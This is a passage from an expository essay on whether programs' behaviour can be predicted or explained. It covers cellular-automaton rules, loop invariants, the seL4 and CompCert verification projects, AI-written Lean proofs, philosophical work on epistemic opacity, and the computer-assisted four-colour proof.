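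Some rules produce patterns that look complicated but have a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they match. Starting from a single 1, this produces an elaborate pattern of triangles. But we can write down the row after 1,024 steps without working out the rows before it. It has a 1 at each end and 2,047 zeros between them. Zwirn and Delahaye note that running Rule 90 for n steps takes time proportional to n², whereas finding the nth row directly takes time proportional to n.

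Rule 110 is almost as simple to state. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Yet Cook (2009) explains in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* that it can imitate any Turing machine, given the right starting row. Some questions about its long-term behaviour are therefore undecidable, by the halting theorem.

Cook's original method seemed to make the imitation extremely slow. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) describes Turlough Neary and Damien Woods's later proof that Rule 110 can do it efficiently. Predicting a cell of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem in P is P-complete if we can translate every other problem in P into it with little computation. So if many processors working together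 could predict Rule 110 dramatically faster than one processor working through the steps, they could speed up every problem in P in the same way. Most computer scientists doubt this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and asserts that predicting Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. P-completeness doesn't establish this, because a single processor might still be able to find the nth row in, say, n^1.5 operations instead of n². The result also concerns arbitrary starting rows, so the pattern that grows from a single 1 might still have a simple description.

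Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both 0. Otherwise, it takes the opposite value to its left neighbour. Starting from a single 1, much of the resulting pattern looks random. Zwirn and Delahaye saw no reasonable way to find the nth row directly, but they had no proof that none exists. They listed both Rule 30 and Rule 110 as candidates for irreducibility. The irreducibility of Rule 30 is therefore a conjecture, supported mostly by people's failure to find a shortcut. Such failures can end after decades, as happened with the five-state machines.

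### Predicting the outline

People don't always need to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether cellular automata become easier to predict when we ignore some of the detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and gave each block a single value that kept only part of the information about its cells. They then looked for a new rule that predicted the block values exactly. Running the original automaton and then summarising the result always had to give the same answer as summarising first and then running the new rule.

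Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. These blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell remains 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Rule 128 is easy to predict because any stretch of 1s shrinks from both ends until it vanishes. We can therefore predict what will happen to large solid areas in Rule 146 without working out the small details.

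They managed to simplify 240 of the 256 rules in some such way. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the rules were simple to begin with, and some of the new rules were about as complicated as the old ones. For Rule 110, the only easily predictable outline they report is trivial. It shows that the sequence 01010 may be present in the starting row but never appears afterwards. Rule 30 was among the 16 rules they couldn't simplify, and they didn't know whether more computing power would have helped.

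*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* argues that almost every rule has a simplified description at a large enough scale. Even if that is right, any simplified description that works counts, and it may leave out what someone wants to know. The paper's examples show that a process with complicated details can be predictable in outline. Whether a useful outline exists has to be worked out for each process and each question.

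### Does the number of variables matter?

The Collatz program has only one variable, yet nobody has a formula for its number of steps, so the number of variables can't be what makes it unpredictable. Programmers can also change that number without changing what a program does. For example, the six variables of the square-root program could be stored in one long number, with the first ten digits reserved for X, the next ten for R and so on. The instructions would be clumsier, but the output would be the same and just as easy to predict.

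A better measure is how much a program can store in total. A program with 20 instructions and one variable that can take 256 values has at most 5,120 states. If it ever returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself for ever, so running it for 5,120 steps shows whether it stops. If the variable can take 2^64 values, as is normal on today's computers, the same check could take more than 11,000 years at a billion steps a second. One ordinary variable is enough to make this method impractical. The Collatz variable and a Turing machine's tape have no size limit.

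Storage makes long and varied runs possible, but a long run can still be predictable. We can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to a billion with one multiplication, and researchers have proved that the six-state record holder will stop. Having more variables makes a program much harder to trace from memory, but the number of variables doesn't determine whether a shortcut exists or how hard it is to find.

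## Can a large program's behaviour be known before it runs?

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but people can still prove things about individual programs. A proof can cover every possible input without anyone running the program on any of them. The square-root program is small enough to show how this works, and how someone can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct proof.

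### One proof for every input

On each pass through its loop, the program replaces the guess R with the average of R and X/R. To find the error in the new guess, we subtract the true root:

(R + X/R)/2 − √X = (R² − 2R√X + X)/(2R) = (R − √X)²/(2R)

The error in the old guess was R − √X, so the new error equals the old error squared, divided by 2R.

R starts at 1, and the average of two positive numbers is positive, so R stays positive for any positive X. This is an invariant, a statement about the variables that stays true however many times a loop repeats. The formula gives another invariant. Each pass squares the error and divides it by 2R, which can't give a negative number, so after the first pass R is never below the root. The error is then smaller than R, so squaring it and dividing by 2R at least halves it. The guesses therefore approach the root for any positive X, and they approach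 it much faster once they are close. With X = 2, the errors after the first three passes are 0.086, 0.0025 and 0.000002. This is the analysis that Minsky said the program needed.

Someone who concluded that the program gives good square roots would still be wrong. The stopping rule that makes the answer inaccurate for X = 0.0001 makes it even less accurate when X is smaller. If X is 0.0000001, the true root is about 0.000316. The guesses roughly halve on each pass, from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125. The square of 0.03125 is just under 0.001, so the loop stops there, with R about 99 times the true root. The proof is correct, but it describes where the guesses would go if the loop continued.

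To avoid this mistake, we need a specification, which states what the output must be like without saying how the program produces it. "R² is within 0.001 of X" is a specification, and the program meets it for positive X. Since R is never below the root, it must end up between √X and √(X + 0.001). For X = 2 this range is narrow, from 1.4142 to 1.4146. For X = 0.0000001 it runs from 0.0003 to 0.0316, so we can see the trouble with small numbers before running the program, by working out the range. If we want every answer to be within a tenth of a per cent of the root, the loop should stop only when R² is within 0.001X of X.

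The algebra also assumes exact arithmetic, but most computers round numbers to about 16 significant digits. If X is 100,000,000,000,002, the computed square of every number in the usual 64-bit format differs from X by more than 0.001, so the loop would never end.

### Dijkstra's manageable programs

A programmer who needs square roots in a larger program can rely on the specification and ignore the loop. If every part of a large program has a specification, people can check one part at a time, using only the specifications of the parts it depends on, without having to keep all the variables in mind.

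Edsger Dijkstra (1972) argued in *The Humble Programmer* that programmers should write only programs they can manage intellectually. He observed that programs for the same task differ enormously in how hard they are to understand, and he believed that every problem a computer can solve has realistic programs that are manageable. He wanted programmers to state an invariant for each loop and prove that the loop ends. They should do this as they write, by first asking what a convincing proof would look like and then building a program to fit it. He thought testing was good at revealing bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

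Some people suspected that the effort needed to understand a program grows with the square of its length. Dijkstra thought it need only grow in proportion to length, because abstraction lets a short piece of reasoning cover a vast number of cases. For example, we can reason about a square-root program for all inputs at once instead of checking it on 2 and then on 3. He had looked for a reason abstraction would fail in large programs and hadn't found one. This is a weak argument, since he might have missed one. He also admitted that it was hard to collect evidence for his belief that dividing programs into well-chosen parts would work widely.

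Dijkstra wanted people to avoid writing programs full of Minsky's courts of appeal. He predicted that before the end of the 1970s programmers would be able to build what were then the hardest systems with a few per cent of the labour they had been taking and almost no bugs, but this didn't happen. The best evidence that proofs can work for large programs came more than thirty years later.

### The seL4 kernel

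A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a kernel with 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written for one type of processor. They wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel responds to each request, and a more detailed one that included the kernel's data structures. They proved that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows. A program called Isabelle checked every step of the proof.

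If its assumptions hold, the proof implies that the kernel never crashes, finishes handling every request and can't be subverted by a malformed one. Klein and colleagues wrote that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". They could predict its response to any request in any state. But someone who wanted to know its exact state after a million requests would still have to run the kernel or work through the requests themselves.

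Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants. Among other things, they let the kernel reuse memory safely. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it has to be sure that nothing still refers to the block's old contents, and searching the whole memory would be slow. The kernel keeps a family tree of the permissions it has granted. The invariants guarantee that if the permission for a block of free memory has no descendants in the tree, nothing anywhere refers to an object in that block. The kernel can therefore do a quick check of the tree instead of searching memory. Its designers needed this guarantee to hold in every run, which a trace of one run could not show.

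The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible, says the proof runs to 200,000 lines and verifies 7,500 lines of C.

People had already used the kernel in student projects and begun adapting it to another processor, and had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. Most were slips such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. So even after some testing, the programmers could not reliably predict what their own code would do.

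Changes could require a lot of new proof work. Klein and colleagues added a new kind of permission that altered less than 5% of the code, but it broke several invariants and took about a person-year to prove safe. This resembles Minsky's story of a patch that interferes with earlier ones, except that the programmers learned from failed proofs which of their beliefs had stopped being true, whereas Minsky's programmer would have found out when the program went wrong.

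The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's fast memory and the hardware worked correctly. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the machine instructions it produced match the C code. That proof took roughly two more person-years.

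The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a place where the kernel's verified code departs from its specification. This claim comes from the kernel's own developers, but they also report defects in every kind of code and assumption that the proof doesn't cover. A post on the seL4 mailing list describes one case in which the kernel halted after it let a program request an operation on read-only memory that the processor did not allow. The proof that the kernel never crashes missed this because it assumed a processor that behaved slightly differently.

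### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Xavier Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C. Its central theorem is that if the original program never performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of a list, any translation CompCert produces behaves as the original prescribes.

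The CompCert compiler translates a program in 14 passes, through 8 intermediate languages. If two passes each preserve a program's behaviour, running one after the other also preserves it. Leroy could therefore verify each pass separately, and nobody had to understand all 14 at once. This is close to what Dijkstra had hoped for.

Leroy also explained how to avoid proving a complicated compiler pass correct. Unproved code does the translation, and a checker compares the result with the original. Only the checker is proved correct, which is easier. If it can't confirm that the two match, the compiler reports an error. People can therefore guarantee, without predicting what the unproved code will produce, that the compiler will never silently accept a wrong translation from it.

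Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) put the work at 50,000 lines for the Coq proof checker and four person-years. By 2018, the program and proof together had reached about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

CompCert has had a tougher independent test than seL4. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and compiled another incorrectly without warning.

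CompCert's mistranslations came from parts that Leroy hadn't proved correct. Csmith tested a later version for about six years of processor time and found no more mistranslations. The testers couldn't try every program, but they found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested and none in CompCert's.

### How far proofs can grow

Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. At seL4's rate, verifying ten million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to length. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that effort grows faster, with the square of the specification's size. Dijkstra doubted a similar law relating effort to the program's length.

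Dividing a program into parts can make it easier to verify. If a 1,000-line specification takes 1,000² units of effort, ten independent 100-line specifications take 10 × 100² units, or a tenth as much. If the parts stay the same size, doubling their number only doubles the effort. Dijkstra could therefore be right about programs that divide into independent parts. Heiser warns that the calculation is very optimistic, because the separate specifications would probably be longer in total. He adds that seL4 doesn't divide well, because its functions depend heavily on one another.

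Heiser and his colleagues are now building LionsOS, an operating system made of small parts that run on top of seL4. One of its drivers, the program that controls a network device, has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same device. The kernel lets the parts interact only through fixed channels, so people can verify each part separately. Early trials suggest that automated tools can do much of this verification. LionsOS has not yet been fully verified, but Heiser expects it to be in 2027.

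### Proofs written by AI

Specialists still write most of seL4's proof by hand, and by 2026 it had grown to more than a million lines. AI systems may make such proofs much less work. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from 2026, describes lean-zip, a file-compression program. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean without human help. One of the main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back.

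Claude was asked to look for bugs in a copy of the code with the theorems and documentation removed, so that it wouldn't know the code was verified. It ran about 106 million tests in 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found that a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as enormous could crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

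Lean's rules prevent many memory errors even in programs that nobody has proved correct, so the absence of such errors is weaker evidence than it may appear. The CompCert tests were more demanding in one respect, because Yang and colleagues checked whether the outputs were right.

The post doesn't report how much work lean-zip's proof took, so we can't compare it with seL4's 11 person-years. Compression is also a fairly self-contained calculation, and probably easier to verify than a kernel. But lean-zip shows that a proof of a working program no longer has to take years of specialists' time. If Lean checks each step, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, though people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they want.

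### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, explain it to one another and use it in their own work, which exposes mistakes. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are so long and tedious. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". They saw little reason for the programmer to feel confident.

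They were right that few people will ever work through half a metre of Isabelle. Klein and colleagues replied to such worries that a machine checks every step, and that Isabelle can export its proofs to a small, simple checker, which people can examine instead of the proof. A long proof then needs no more trust than a short one. This answers the worry about mistakes, but it doesn't give readers the understanding that mathematicians get from a good argument. The invariants provide some of that understanding. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, they give experts and kernel programmers an immense amount of useful information.

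People can also test a verified program, as they did with CompCert. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's own blog, quoted the result under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen". The critics of 1979 didn't have this kind of evidence. Outsiders produced it by trying to break the program, which is itself a social process, although it didn't require anyone to read the proof.

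De Millo and colleagues also doubted that proofs about small textbook algorithms would lead to proofs about real software. The proofs of seL4 and CompCert are counterexamples for programs of around ten thousand lines or somewhat more, but they leave the question open for programs of ten million lines.

### Between the tested points

David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed American defence against nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* he explained why he thought nobody could trust its software. Engineers can test an amplifier with a few signals and infer how it behaves between them, because a small change in the signal makes only a small change in the output. But in a digital system, changing one bit can produce completely different behaviour, and large programs have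 far too many states to test them all.

The memory error in Lean's runtime is an example. To store n bytes of data, the runtime adds 24 to n and requests that much memory. If n is 2^64 − 25, the sum is the largest number a 64-bit variable can hold, so if n is one higher, the sum wraps round to zero. A tester could try millions of ordinary sizes without finding the error, and n has too many possible values to try them all.

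This is a strong objection to relying on tests, and Dijkstra would have agreed with it. A proof also covers the inputs between those tested. Anyone trying to prove that the runtime always requests more than n bytes would have got stuck on the case where the sum wraps round. But Parnas didn't expect proofs to solve the problem for missile defence. Its designers couldn't know beforehand what the enemy's missiles and decoys would be like, so they couldn't write a specification they had good reason to trust.

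### What a specification leaves out

Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program would count as verified, because it never produces a wrong translation. Similarly, the lean-zip theorem that decompression recovers the original data would hold for a compressor and decompressor that both leave every file unchanged. The agents proved other theorems about the compression method, but a user who wants smaller files has to check that some theorem or test covers file size.

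Klein and colleagues accept that their proof can't guarantee that seL4's specification describes what users expect, but they argue that errors are easier to find in the specification because it is about a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts. Heiser adds that people's expectations are informal, so nobody can prove that a specification captures all of them. Researchers can narrow the gap by proving that the specification has particular properties people care about. In 2014 Klein and colleagues reported doing this for security, including a proof that the kernel stops programs from changing data without permission. This took only about seven person-months, because they could reason about the specification instead of the C code.

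While proving that programs running on the seL4 kernel can't leak information to one another, researchers discovered many routes by which information could leak unless users configured the kernel to block them. Some of these surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The code followed its specification, but its developers hadn't foreseen everything the specification allowed.

In 1980 Rosenberg objected more broadly that verification mostly deals with the program, whereas people need to understand a system that also includes the program's designers, maintainers and users. A payroll program may meet its specification while a firm uses it to pay workers whose contracts it was never meant to cover. No proof about the program would reveal that mistake, but someone who knew the contracts could find it without reading any code.

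## Why does a complete trace not always explain the output?

A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 in a loop produces a million running totals, and a full trace would include all of them, from 1, 3, 6 and 10 up to 500,000,500,000. Reading one total a second would take nearly twelve days without a break, and the reader might still not know why the program ended on that number.

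The pairing used for the sum to a billion also works here, and gives the formula n(n + 1)/2, where n is the last number added. The formula provides an invariant for the loop: after k passes, the total is k(k + 1)/2. The next pass adds k + 1, which makes the total (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, the same formula with k + 1 in place of k. This one formula therefore accounts for all million totals, and for runs that nobody has made. For example, if the programmer had stopped the loop one pass early, the output would have been 499,999,500,000.

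The trace includes every step, but no statement of how the totals are related. It may still help a reader work that out. Doubling the first four totals gives 2, 6, 12 and 20, which are 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5, and many people would guess the formula from that pattern.

No such formula is known for SHA-256, although its trace can be far shorter. SHA-256 is a hash function, a procedure that turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, here 256 bits (binary digits). People use it to check that nobody has altered a file. It cuts the data into blocks and puts each block through 64 rounds, using eight working variables of 32 bits each. In every round, six of the variables take over a neighbour's old value. The program calculates the other two by shifting, comparing and adding old values, along with a fixed constant and a number derived from the data. One comparison takes three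 variables and keeps, at each position, the bit that most of them have.

A patient person could compute the SHA-256 hash of a short message with pencil and paper in a few days. Written in hexadecimal, the output for "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Changing the input to "Hello", a difference of one bit, gives an output that begins 185f8db3. A trace shows every step that produced each output, but nobody has found a shorter explanation of why the first begins with a 2, or proved that none exists. The only known way to find out what a different letter would have done is to run the program again.

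Other questions about SHA-256 are easy to answer. The output has 256 bits because it is made up of eight 32-bit variables. It looks random because the designers chose operations that spread the effect of every input bit across the whole output. So we can explain why hashes in general look patternless without being able to explain any particular one.

### Steps that nobody can check

Philosophers of science call such difficulties epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter to its result. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A programmer who inherits a program without notes faces only the first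 kind of opacity. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque, because no human can examine and justify every element of the computation behind a simulation.

He also quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer following every molecule in a glass of water. It would leave a "mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. This problem differs from the one in the definition, since a person could know every number on the tape and still not see the turbulence. Humphreys accepted that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to a simulation's equations. The formula for the sum removes the opacity of the million additions in much the same way.

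Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objected that it isn't clear which elements are relevant. Large elements, such as the state of a simulated climate on each date, obviously matter, but scientists can learn them by reading the output. Elements as small as single additions are too numerous for anyone to know them all, but it is doubtful that every one matters. The summing loop supports this doubt, because someone who understands the formula and has never seen the 734,212th total isn't missing anything important.

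In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) tried to make the definition more exact. They treated a computation as an argument that justifies its result, so the relevant elements are the argument's steps. A person can fail to know these steps in two ways. The computer may produce and discard them too fast for the person to access, or the person may have access to all of them but be unable to survey them, that is, to check that each one follows the rules. They called an argument surveyable if it is finite and someone can check it in a finite time, though how much time is acceptable depends on who is checking. They also used "impossible" in an everyday sense, to mean beyond the limits of human time, space and mental capacity.

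By this standard the hash of "hello" needn't be opaque, because a person can write down every value and check it. But checking the steps only confirms that the output is correct, and leaves the person with no better idea why it begins with a 2.

Durán and Formanek mainly asked whether researchers may believe results they can't survey. They answered that researchers may if the process that produces the results is reliable, a position they call computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the program and the model, checks of whether results hold under different assumptions, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

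Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers who make images of black holes can rely on machine-learning methods whose workings they can't follow, as long as other methods provide independent checks. But Doboszewski and Elder think one form of opacity is still harmful. Modellers don't fully understand why simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, succeed or fail, and machine-learning methods that depend on those simulations would inherit their problems. So independent checks can justify belief in a result, but people who want to improve a faulty model still need to know why it behaves as it does.

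Julian Newman doubted that human limits make simulations opaque. In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, he argued that they are opaque because their developers neglect good software engineering. Durán and Formanek replied that good engineering also hides details on purpose, such as the loop inside a ready-made square-root function. Better engineering also wouldn't make SHA-256 less opaque, because its code is already short and tidy.

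### Susan and the sea level

Beisbart imagined a super-scientist called Susan who knows every calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a variable v rose above 1 at some step, and that one step earlier v was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. But she may not realise that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to work out what would have happened if one calculation had gone differently. Beisbart concluded that opacity involves more than unknown or unchecked steps. He proposed that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and used it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

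Beisbart distinguishes knowing why from understanding why. HadCM3, a British climate model, predicted that global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know why the model gave this figure if they know its starting state and its equations and have good evidence that the program solves the equations accurately. To understand why, they would also need to be able to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what changes would reduce it to 0.32 metres. He thinks this is extremely difficult, because nobody can solve the equations without lengthy computation.

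Scientists can alter the model and run it again. Beisbart replied that this takes a lot of computing. He cited a test in which one processor took about four hours to simulate a month with a low-resolution version of the model. At that rate, simulating the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. He added that scientists usually learn only rough lessons from many runs, such as that rainfall increases when a certain number goes up.

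The argument about computing time doesn't apply to SHA-256, because a computer can hash an altered message almost instantly. Anyone can find out how changing a letter would change the hash, but each answer covers only one message, whereas the formula for the sum covers every n. This suggests a stricter test than Beisbart's. A person would understand an output only if the same reason also explained other cases without a fresh run for each.

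The two programs also differ when we reason backwards from the output. If the summing program prints 5,050, we can work out with a little algebra that it stopped at 100. Finding a message whose hash begins with eight chosen characters would take about four billion attempts on average, because no known method does much better than trial and error.

### Algorithm, code and run

Sometimes a trace fails to explain the output because the problem lies elsewhere. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general method the program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that method. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the data and the hardware.

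Creel's examples show that people can understand one aspect of a program, such as its algorithm, its code or a particular run, without understanding another. Developers of climate models add local fixes that have no basis in theory, until nobody is sure what method the whole model follows. Scientists working on the Dark Energy Survey used two software packages for the same calculation and discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. The misprinted V in the square-root program is a fault in the code, since Heron's method is sound. The bad answers for small numbers come from the stopping rule, so they would appear in any faithful version of the program.

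In 2004 Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel gives two objections. Examining every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime. Even if a person managed it, they might not understand how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result. SHA-256 is a good example of the second problem because a person could examine all its steps in less than a lifetime.

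Creel reports that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (not the Richard Lipton who attacked program proofs) called a model simulatable if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. She objects that following one run isn't enough. A huge program may print an error message as soon as it receives an empty file, and anyone can follow that run without understanding the rest of the program. She thinks people need to know how the program's parts are related, since nobody can trace its endless possible inputs.

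Her objection doesn't apply to short messages hashed with SHA-256, which all go through the same instructions in the same order. A person who can follow one can follow any of them. The algorithm is public, the code is readable, and a computer can record every value in a run, so SHA-256 seems transparent in all three of Creel's senses. She might reply that structural transparency includes understanding how the code brings about its result, and that we lack this for SHA-256. A better diagram of the code wouldn't give us that understanding. We would need a mathematical discovery about the function, which may not be possible.

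### Who wants to know?

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) argues that which elements of a system are relevant depends on who is asking and why. His example is a program that estimates the risk of lending someone money. A bank teller needs to know what kind of information to enter and which output to pass on, while an engineer trying to improve the program needs to know about the variables in between. This is close to Rosenberg's point about the clerks and analysts who used the same airline system, but Zednik adds that better tools can let people learn things about a system that they otherwise couldn't. He applies this to machine learning, where the opacity of neural networks raises further problems.

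Beisbart was reluctant to let relevance depend on people's aims, because he thought this would make opacity depend on arbitrary interests. That danger seems smaller once someone has asked a definite question, because their interests don't determine the answer. If they ask why the program printed 500,000,500,000 and not 499,999,500,000, it is because the loop included the last number. If they ask why the sum is even, it is because it equals 500,000 × 1,000,001. An engineer who suspects a faulty memory chip needs the individual totals in the trace, and can use the formula to check each one.

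### Does explaining a result mean being able to predict it?

The formula for the sum both explains the output and predicts it. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that all scientific explanations can also be used to predict. They thought that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the circumstances at the time. For example, we can deduce a cannonball's path from Newton's laws and the way the gun is fired, which explains the path if we do it after the shot and predicts it if we do it before. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, reports that this "symmetry thesis" was heavily criticized and that most philosophers had abandoned it by the late 1960s.

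If we treat a program's rules as laws of nature, the trace of "hello" meets Hempel and Oppenheim's standard. The output follows from the rules and the message, and someone could have deduced it before the computer ran. But the deduction would take no less work than running the program, so it wouldn't count as a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim considered the logical form of an explanation and not the amount of work it takes, so by their account a million additions and a one-line formula explain the sum equally well.

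Critics of the thesis also pointed out that people can predict things they can't explain. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but it doesn't cause the rain. Similarly, someone who keeps a list of old hashes can look up the output for "hello" without knowing why it is correct.

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the thesis with explanations that couldn't have served as predictions. In one of his cases, which Kitcher describes, a mayor develops paresis, a disease of the brain. His untreated syphilis explains this, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis. A program that always gives the same output from the same starting state has no such element of chance, but people often don't know the full state of a machine or what will happen to it. Nobody could have predicted which bit a cosmic ray would flip in a balloon telescope, yet the flipped bit would explain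 a corrupted reading.

In another of Scriven's examples, you knock a table with your knee, an ink bottle falls over and the ink ruins the carpet. Scriven argued that you can be certain the knock explains the stain without knowing any laws of physics, and that a caveman could have given the same explanation. Hempel answered in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that the explanation assumes such knocks generally have such effects. He also pointed out that the knock doesn't explain the stain's size or shape, which no known law would let us deduce from it.

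Hempel's reply is useful for programs because it requires us to specify which feature of an output we want to explain. Just as the knock explains why there is a stain, the design of SHA-256 explains why the output for "hello" looks random, but not why it has those exact characters. People who disagree about whether anyone can explain a program's output may have different features in mind.

Douglas thinks philosophers went too far in separating explanation from prediction, though she doesn't want to revive the symmetry thesis. She suggests judging scientific explanations by their ability to generate new predictions. The formula for the sum does very well by that measure, but a trace of "hello" lets us predict little beyond another run on the same message.

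### The four-colour theorem

The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. (Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours.) It is easy to show that three colours aren't always enough. Belgium, France and Germany all border one another, and all three border Luxembourg, so these four countries need four colours. Showing that no map needs a fifth is much harder. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977 that relied on a computer.

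They began by supposing some maps do need five colours. One of these must have the fewest countries, so four colours are enough for every smaller map. Suppose this smallest map contains a country with only three neighbours. We can merge the country into one of them to get a smaller map, and colour that with four colours. When we separate the country again, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the country. So the map didn't need five colours, and the smallest exception can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if this kind of argument rules it out.

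Appel and Haken found 1,834 arrangements and showed that the smallest exception would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that every arrangement was reducible, so there could be no smallest exception, and therefore no exception at all. The computer took more than a month, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024).

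Duede and Davey describe the task as checking that four colours are enough for each of 1,834 graphs (networks that represent maps). But Beisbart says the computer checked reducibility, which is what the proof requires. For each arrangement, the computer had to show that if four colours are enough for the smaller map, they are also enough once the arrangement is back in place, if necessary after changing some colours in the rest of the map. Colouring the arrangement by itself wouldn't show this.

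In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey this proof. According to Duede and Davey, he argued that people who believed the theorem were relying on the claim that carefully written programs reliably give true results. We learn from experience whether that claim is true, so Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem the way scientists know the result of an experiment. The philosopher Paul Teller replied that mathematicians had surveyed the arrangements, using the computer as an aid.

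Tyler Burge defended the proof by comparing the computer to human memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof can rely on her memory of having proved an earlier step without first testing that memory. In Burge's view, the computer was likewise doing Appel and Haken's reasoning for them, and they could believe its output unless they had reason to suspect a fault. Duede and Davey agree, because Appel and Haken knew what method the program was following and could in principle have said what it was doing at any point.

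Later work has made the proof much harder to doubt. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler version with 633 arrangements, again using a computer. Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof based on it in 2005. Coq, the proof checker later used for the five-state busy beaver, verified the mathematical argument and the correctness of the procedures that tested the arrangements. People still have to trust Coq and the machine it runs on, but no longer a program written just for this theorem.

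These arguments are about whether the theorem is true and how we know it. The proof only partly explains why it is true. The argument about the smallest exception explains how checking a finite list of arrangements can prove the theorem for infinitely many maps, and the case of three neighbours is completely clear. But nobody has given a general reason why all 633 arrangements are reducible. The computer tested them one at a time, and every test succeeded. Formal verification makes us surer of each test but doesn't explain why they all succeed.

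Some map-colouring problems have short proofs. In 1890 Percy Heawood proved that five colours are enough for any flat map, and his proof is short enough for a student to follow. He also proved that seven colours are enough for any map on a doughnut-shaped surface, and that some of these maps need all seven. A similarly short proof for four colours on a flat map may exist, but Duede and Davey note that nobody has yet produced one that a mathematician can check without a computer.

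## Must a useful program be one its authors cannot predict?

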